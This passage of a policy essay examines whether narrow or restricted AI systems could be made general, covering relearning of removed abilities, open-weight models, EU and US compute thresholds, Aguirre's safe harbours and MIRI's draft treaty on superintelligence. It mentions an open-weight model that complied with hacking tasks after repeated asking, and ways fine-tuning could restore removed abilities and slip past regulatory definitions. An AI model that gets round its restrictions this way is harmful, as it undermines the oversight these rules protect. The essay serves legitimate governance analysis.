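For removed abilities, defenders of restriction can point to the methods that made relearning many times slower. Critics reply that even the slowest relearning in those experiments took a small fraction of the original training. For interface limits, defenders can say that customers never have access to the weights. That holds only until an employee leaks them or a thief copies them, so the restriction depends on the company's security. For permissions, the best defense is that letting a system act alone achieves little if it is bad at doing so, but systems are less often bad at it now than when AutoGPT came out.

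The second premise is weakest for narrow training. Most people who might want to turn a narrow system into a general one lack the computation, and nobody has shown that starting from a narrow network saves much of it. Critics can answer that the price is falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but that once any model reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it drops dramatically.

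Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fit this pattern. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, which is less than twice the computation used for Evo 2. Epoch also combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released as a frontier model six months earlier.

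However, cheaper training supports the critics' argument less than it seems to, because it lowers the cost of building a general model from random weights just as much as the cost of building one from a narrow network. More people can then afford a general system, but a narrow system is still not a shortcut to one.

### Whether anyone would want to convert a narrow system

People who own a restricted general system have good reasons to loosen its limits, including the economic pressure that Branwen describes. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes another temptation, which comes from the restriction itself. People who use a general AI to carry out a series of limited orders hold unusual power and face a moral hazard for as long as they use it, whereas an AI that pursued long-term goals on its own would mainly tempt its makers during development. In the discussion below the article, one participant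 argues that an order-following system would also need a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical, especially once people needed help from other AI systems to make those decisions.

These reasons apply to general systems with limits on them. The owner of a truly narrow system might see no benefit in making it general. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* argues that 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military objective, if both sides had the same data, memory and computation. The essay offers this as a bet, and the leading coding systems are evidence against it. Even if the essay is right about most fields, that would not refute the third premise, which requires only one capable person or company to disagree.

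A much stronger objection is that anyone who wants a general system can already get one. Companies sell general models, and some developers publish the weights of theirs, making them *open-weight* models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. One open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5, which had been OpenAI's flagship the previous August. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year.

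Open-weight models are also cheap to use and easy to misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At list prices, a long simulated attack on a company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

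The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, companies that host open-weight models for private testers may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference. In October 2026, Epoch put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Even an eight-month gap would hardly affect the argument, because an eight-month-old general model is still general. Someone who downloads one skips the trillions of tokens of training needed to teach Evo 2 English.

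The third premise therefore fails, for now, for systems that are narrow because of their training. It is fairly weak for models that have had one subject removed, since a person who wants that subject can usually find another model that still has it. Some customers have a reason to get around interface limits, if only to use an expensive model while a shop pays for it, but a serious user would buy access. The premise is stronger for limits on permissions, because a company that already relies on a general model may gain a lot by letting it act alone, and buying a second model wouldn't provide this.

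This objection depends on general models staying available. If governments took them off the market and stopped companies from training more, people would again have reasons to convert a narrow system. Those reasons would grow stronger the better the policy worked, because anyone with a general system would have something their rivals lacked. The objection is therefore least useful to the strongest supporters of restriction, who want it to apply to everyone.

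Even then, someone who wanted a general system would do better to fine-tune an old open-weight model than to convert a DNA model. AISI notes that developers cannot take back published weights, since people can copy them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A narrow system would appeal mainly to someone who wanted to surpass all the published models, and that person would need an enormous training run anyway.

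### Barriers outside the design

The fourth premise is the least technical. Laws, inspections and good security might stop people who could otherwise make a restricted system general. Critics who assume that nothing will stop them need to say why.

Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for restricting a technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes what it took to limit their spread: an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The effort was enormous, but the limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Sotala and Yampolskiy are more pessimistic about AI. They find no case of people permanently giving up a general technology with as many uses as AI. China abandoned seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms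 in the 1600s, but China now has a navy, and Japan fought in the Second World War.

Toner explains why the nuclear comparison may mislead. She imagines that a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it. She thinks a fixed level of AI ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, similarly takes fewer resources to reach over time. Controls on the most advanced systems are more realistic, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

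Outside barriers therefore work best against the conversions that are already difficult. If someone had to pretrain a frontier model to make a narrow system general, the chips would be hard to hide. No inspector would notice an operator deleting the software around a model or giving it permission to send payments, or a person restoring a deleted subject on a few chips at home. Governments could try to control the weights instead, but this works only for weights that nobody has published. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking risks apparently does not cover open-weight models so far.

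The premises are also linked, because their plausibility depends on the kind of system being restricted. For a narrow network, the change is large, few people want to make it, and outsiders could probably detect it, so three of the four premises are weak. For a general model with limited permissions, all four premises are plausible, but the conclusion is trivial because the general system already exists.

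### Three meanings of "safe"

Part of the dispute comes from people calling a restricted design "safe" without saying what it is safe from. The word can mean at least three things.

One claim is that a narrow system will not become general by itself while people use it. This is true of most current products, because their weights stay fixed after training. Stockfish, for example, will not learn chemistry by playing more chess. The claim is less certain for a system that keeps learning during use, or that can write and run its own programs. It also doesn't cover training, when a system could become more general than its makers intended.

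Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discusses this last danger in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. It suggests that developers could push an AI trained on a narrower range of scientific data further than current systems before the first warning signs appeared, perhaps far enough to get cures for cancer. But it expects that such an AI would still develop its own goals if it grew too large and too smart. Some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so MIRI does not assume that an AI trained only on medicine would stay confined to medicine. Evo 2's ability to learn rules from examples gives this worry some support, though it is far from general intelligence, let alone from having goals.

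Another claim is that people cannot easily make the system general. The retailer's customer-service bot will not become general on its own, but its operator could convert it in minutes. A developer who has tested the bot for months without seeing it leave its subject has evidence only that it is stable in use.

The remaining claim is that building the system does not spread knowledge that helps others build general ones. This claim can be false for a narrow project even when the other two are true. For example, developers of language models can use the architecture and code from the Evo 2 project without using the DNA model itself. Such know-how is probably the most important thing a strong narrow system contributes to general AI, and no limit on the system's weights, interface or permissions can stop it from spreading. Its effect is hard to measure, though, because so many developers of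 general systems also publish useful methods.

### The case for buying time

A restriction that will eventually fail can still be worth having, depending on what people do in the meantime. Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. In this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, hospitals and power companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and build systems for detecting new diseases. She favours modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying the release of open-weight models, but thinks trying to block access indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

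*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a necessary complement to changing what AI systems can do. On this view, restriction and preparation are each more useful when combined.

How much a delay helps depends on how long the defensive work takes. AISI describes the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag closed ones as preparation time for defenders, and its earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months. Half a year is enough to repair known weaknesses in important software, but probably not to replace a country's old industrial control systems. Some defences need a much shorter delay. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Firefox's makers could protect users from such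 attacks by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

Delay might also give researchers time to learn how to make general systems safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal to build tightly constrained systems first and use them to verify the designs of more intelligent ones. They also think cheap, easy-to-use confinement software could help a project that had built a general AI by accident and had made few preparations. Toner, however, doesn't extend her case for buffers to loss of control, because societies have long experience of adapting to tools that bad actors misuse but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

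### The case that delay breeds false confidence

Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that confinement could give research teams a false sense of security, because they might feel they had been careful enough just by following a standard procedure. A label such as "narrow" could have the same effect on regulators and customers.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) go further in *AI Safety* and argue that postponing failure can make it worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They make three assumptions about AI: a serious safety failure will happen eventually, it will probably be worse the more powerful AI is at the time, and safety measures tend to postpone it until AI is more powerful. If all three are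 right, people should not add the safety measures.

An optimist might reply that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others might accept that failure will come but try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that both plans depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect reliability gets increasingly hard to achieve, while doing damage requires no precision.

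One could also object that later failures matter as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack to succeed will be a larger one, but we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree when the later disasters are certain to happen anyway. They doubt that this is true of AI, and add that if AI looks safe it may attract more funding, which could make the worst disaster happen sooner.

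Whether this argument counts against restriction depends on whether AI systems' ability keeps rising during the delay. Suppose that ability starts at 1 in year 1 and rises by one unit a year, and that the harm from a failure is the square of the ability. A failure in year 2 does 4 units of harm. If a safety measure postpones the failure to year 5 while ability keeps rising, the harm is 25. If the restriction holds ability at its year-2 level until year 5, the harm is still 4, and people have had three more years to prepare. But if someone converts the restricted system in year 5 using that year's chips and published methods, the harm could be close to 25.

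Interface and permission limits are most like the chalk. They let a company sell a general model as a safe, narrow product, and the sales help pay for a stronger model inside the next version. Narrow training is less like the chalk because the system never acquires the general ability that would make a failure worse. It would be more like the chalk if narrow projects kept improving methods and buying chips that a later general system could use. Restricting products but not research and computation could therefore delay general AI while making the eventual jump in ability larger.

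A restriction can also create false confidence even if it never fails. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that some serious risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, do not depend on general AI. A biology model that always stays narrow could still help an expert design a pathogen.

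## Rules that rely on restriction, and the time conversion would take

A narrow biology model may be dangerous, but most laws and proposals on advanced AI would impose lighter requirements on its developer than on the developer of a general model. This creates a loophole if a developer can train a narrow system and make it general later. How serious the loophole is depends on whether the rules apply before the training run that makes the system general, only once the general system is on sale, or not at all.

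### Legal definitions in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that provide *general-purpose AI models* to document them and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. It defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider sells them. The model inside the retailer's bot therefore counts as general-purpose, however narrow the product is.

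"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. In the Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts examined eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

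The test is only indicative. The news site PYMNTS reports that some models fall outside the category even though they took as much computation to train as a general one, because they can only transcribe speech or read text aloud. Evo 2 presumably falls outside it too, because it generates DNA rather than language, although its training took more than 20 times the threshold.

The definition covers a finished conversion. If Evo 2's developers trained it on English until it could answer questions on most subjects, it would pass both parts of the test, and they would have the same duties as any other provider. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before a training run of this size, so regulators might first hear of the conversion when the general model was released.

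The guidelines have a separate rule for companies that modify a model that is already general-purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, such a company becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission assumes the change is significant if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, whose retrained model still counts as the same model.

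A third is a very high threshold for someone restoring an ability that a developer has removed. In the longest relearning test by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning took about 0.06 per cent as much computation as pretraining, so someone could fine-tune for 600 times as long before reaching a third. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The high threshold is deliberate. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson explains that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making only small changes should not carry the full burden.

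The rule suits a business that adapts a model to its own documents, but it would miss most attempts to restore a removed ability. Regulators can still judge a case by its effects, but only if they know that someone changed the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that even when the rule applies, the company's duties cover only its modification, unless the model is one with systemic risk.

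American state laws on frontier models set much higher compute thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used the same figure and added a cost threshold. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, even if their own training was small.

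Neither threshold would apply to a converted Evo 2. If its developers added another 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training on text, the total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴, less than a twentieth of 10²⁶. These laws exempt general systems of moderate size as well as nearly all narrow systems, so a developer gains little under them by calling a system narrow.

### Aguirre's safe harbours

Narrowness matters more in Aguirre's proposal. The developer of a highly autonomous, general and capable system would face *strict liability*, which means paying for any harm the system did even if nobody could prove negligence. Other companies involved would share the liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre also proposes exemptions, called safe harbours, that would return a developer to ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive. The developer would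 have to show this in a safety case, a documented argument that an agency or accredited auditor must approve.

Aguirre's proposed regulation follows the same pattern. A developer could train a system that was strong in only one of the three properties without telling anyone. It would have to register with a national authority for a system strong in two, and get advance approval of a safety and security plan for one strong in all three. Aguirre writes of prohibiting full AGI, but his table of tiers would allow a developer to build it with this approval. The only outright ban applies to systems that exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use. A conversion that took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.2% of the training limit, so whether it was regulated would depend on how the three properties were defined.

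Two of Aguirre's definitions cover what a system could do if modified. A system counts as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long or complex tasks without much human oversight. It counts as passive only if its ability to act alone stays very limited "even under modest modification". Karnofsky's tool, which a programmer could turn into an agent by replacing one line, would therefore not count as passive. The definition of narrow has no such clause and requires only a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that the developer specifically designed and trained the system to do.

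This omission hardly matters for a protein predictor, since no modest modification would make it general. It also does not obviously help the retailer, because the model inside the bot had broad training. It matters more for systems in between, such as a general model that a company has fine-tuned to refuse every request except questions about its software. The company could argue that it designed and trained this system for one task, even if a short fine-tuning run would restore the model's other abilities. Adding Aguirre's own phrase about modest modification to the definition would fix the omission. Developers would then have to include relearning tests in their safety cases.

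Other parts of the proposal guard against this kind of evasion. Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. A fine-tuned or distilled model's total training computation would also include that of the model it came from, so a developer could not distil a very large model into a small one and claim the exemption for small systems. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it was both narrow and passive.

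Aguirre concedes that the dangerous combination is harder to avoid than one might like. Pushing one property very far tends to raise the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting autonomy by training systems to be poor at planning, or by building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. To limit the generality of any single system, he favours combining several components, none of them close to AGI, into a larger system that people can monitor and understand. That larger system would be general and highly capable, so its safety would depend on human oversight rather than narrowness.

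### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, rely less on definitions and more on inspection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI that is much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would carry out the rules. The treaty sets different limits for new systems and for further training of existing ones.

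| Computation in the training run | New system | Further training of an existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Inspection and approval | Inspection and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspection and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Fine-tuning counts as training, and all training of a system older than the treaty falls under the limits for existing systems. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large modifications.

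Under the treaty's limits, someone converting Evo 2 could use at most 10²³ FLOP if they started from its weights, but ten times as much if they started from random weights. Even if the old weights saved a third of the work, starting over would be the better choice. The treaty thus removes any advantage of already owning a narrow system, at least for conversions of this size.

It does much less to stop people from restoring abilities to a general model. With 10²² FLOP, someone could train DeepSeek V3 on about 45 billion more tokens without approval, roughly 150 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest relearning test. Changing an interface, a prompt or a set of permissions doesn't count as training. This fits the treaty's purpose, since Scher and colleagues want to stop more capable systems from appearing while people keep using existing ones. In August 2025 they judged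 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and warned that monitoring would become harder if models improved before the treaty began.

Before starting a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to report all its training code and data, and the expected computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and could make only small changes to the procedure during the run, agreed beforehand. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked worrying.

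Reviewing the data is the most direct check on a conversion. An inspector might overlook a few edits to the code, but could hardly miss trillions of tokens of web pages. The difficult cases are legitimate narrow projects that need some general data, as Alibaba's coding models did. Inspectors would have to decide how much text a medical or driving system could train on before it became a general system. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a new AI's capabilities before training it.

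### What an exemption leaves behind

The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe, though the United States or China could veto an exemption. An exempt run could even exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which runs are otherwise banned, under supervision. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could get a presumption of approval.

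Most narrow systems would not need the exemption. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, which puts it far below 10²² FLOP. The exemption matters for the few narrow projects as large as Evo 2. After its approved run, such a project still has the things a conversion needs: chips, a team that has completed a large training run, and software that works at that scale. A conversion also needs a large collection of text.

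The treaty requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to be in a declared facility where inspectors can check its use. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore allow only slow connections in most facilities, which would make large training runs impractical there. An exempt project needs fast connections, so it would lose this physical barrier and depend on monitoring alone.

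Skills are harder to control. The treaty encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but restricts research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train general systems. A single project can do both. Evo 2's architecture, for example, might also reduce the computation needed to train language models. The treaty would let officials change which research is restricted and place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research.

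Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. Exempt projects would keep some of these people in practice, which would shorten the preparation for a later conversion. But leaving them unemployed could be worse. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less likely to help other countries build nuclear weapons. Narrow AI projects could serve the same purpose for AI researchers.

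### How long a conversion would take

The length of a training run depends mainly on the chips available:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of their top speed that the chips reach. It is below 1 because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100's top speed is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

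Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 50 per cent. Sixteen H100s would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, passing the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but taking two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. This is partly why they chose 16 chips as the largest cluster that could go unmonitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

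A large narrow project would have far more chips. Suppose its owner wants a general model as good as DeepSeek V3, and that starting from the narrow system saves a third of the computation, leaving 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 2,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers and a more cautious utilisation of 40 per cent, the run takes:

2.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days

Without the saving, the run would take 48 days, so starting from the narrow system's weights saves at most 16 days and may save nothing. With 16 chips at the same settings, the shorter run would take 11 years, so having the chips matters far more than having the narrow system.

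If the other steps, such as preparing the text and testing the model, took 90 days, the whole conversion would take 122 days with the saving and 138 without it. An experienced team that had prepared in advance could be much faster, which is another reason the people who remain after an exempt project ends matter.

Converting a restricted general system is far quicker, even when it takes some training. One H100 could complete the longest relearning run by O'Brien and colleagues in about nine hours, although their model had still not caught up by the end.

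Any conversion time that depends on training gets shorter as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example would fall as follows.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 2,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 32 days | 11 years |
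| 1 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 11 days | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.6 days | 15 months |
| 3 | 8.1 × 10²² | 29 hours | 5 months |
| 5 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | 17 days |

After three years, the conversion would fit under the treaty's limit for existing systems, and after five it would need no approval. The trend may not continue so steadily. The shortest times are also unrealistic, because a network's adjustments have to happen one after another, however many chips it runs on. Aguirre cites a slightly slower rate for image recognition, a reduction of 2.5 times a year, which would stretch the five years to about six. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

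The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds. In an emergency it could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Lower thresholds would bring smaller computers under the rules. To keep the same control over AI abilities, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. By the third year, a single H100 would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor ordinary people's computers and doubt that governments could, so their treaty restricts research on better training methods as well as large training runs.

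### Comparison with nuclear breakout

In nuclear arms control, *breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Building a usable weapon takes longer. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen the country's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, which would give other governments time to respond. Scher and colleagues use the same term for the time between starting to build superintelligence and succeeding.

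A stock of partly enriched uranium greatly shortens breakout, because enriching uranium to the level most power stations use takes roughly 70 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A narrow AI system provides much less of a head start, since its weights might save a third of the work of building a general one, or none of it. Chips are a closer match for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because both can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes. Inspectors worried about conversion should therefore pay more attention to how many chips a narrow project has than to what its model can already do.

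Existing chips also make breakout fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided against dismantling because existing AI services are valuable and they think inspectors can monitor the chips. Their draft treaty would allow limits on annual chip production, so that no country could build up a large surplus. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. However, a government determined to break out might ignore these duties. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's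 chips.

Stopping a breakout requires responding before it finishes. Under the draft, a country that another member suspects of cheating has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the coalition's leaders order an inspection. If a secret training run took 32 days and others became suspicious on the first day, inspectors could arrive more than three weeks before it ended. If three years of progress had cut the run to 29 hours, it would finish before the explanation was due. Continuous monitoring could reveal a forbidden run sooner at a declared facility, so the slower procedure matters most for hidden chips.

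But a country would have little reason to break out for a general model at the level of DeepSeek V3, because anyone can already download one. A more serious breakout would aim to surpass existing models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Aguirre's range for the leading models of March 2025, would take four years on 2,000 H100s at the settings used above, or 29 days on 100,000. Scher and colleagues think data centres of that size are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find ones a tenth as large.

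Exempting a medical project with 2,000 chips would therefore carry little risk of this kind at first. An exempt project with 100,000 chips could complete a frontier-scale run in about a month, whatever it had trained before. After three years of progress at the rate above, the smaller project could train an equally capable model within 54 days. To keep breakout slow, the coalition would have to limit the number of chips in exempt projects and keep lowering that limit as training methods improved.
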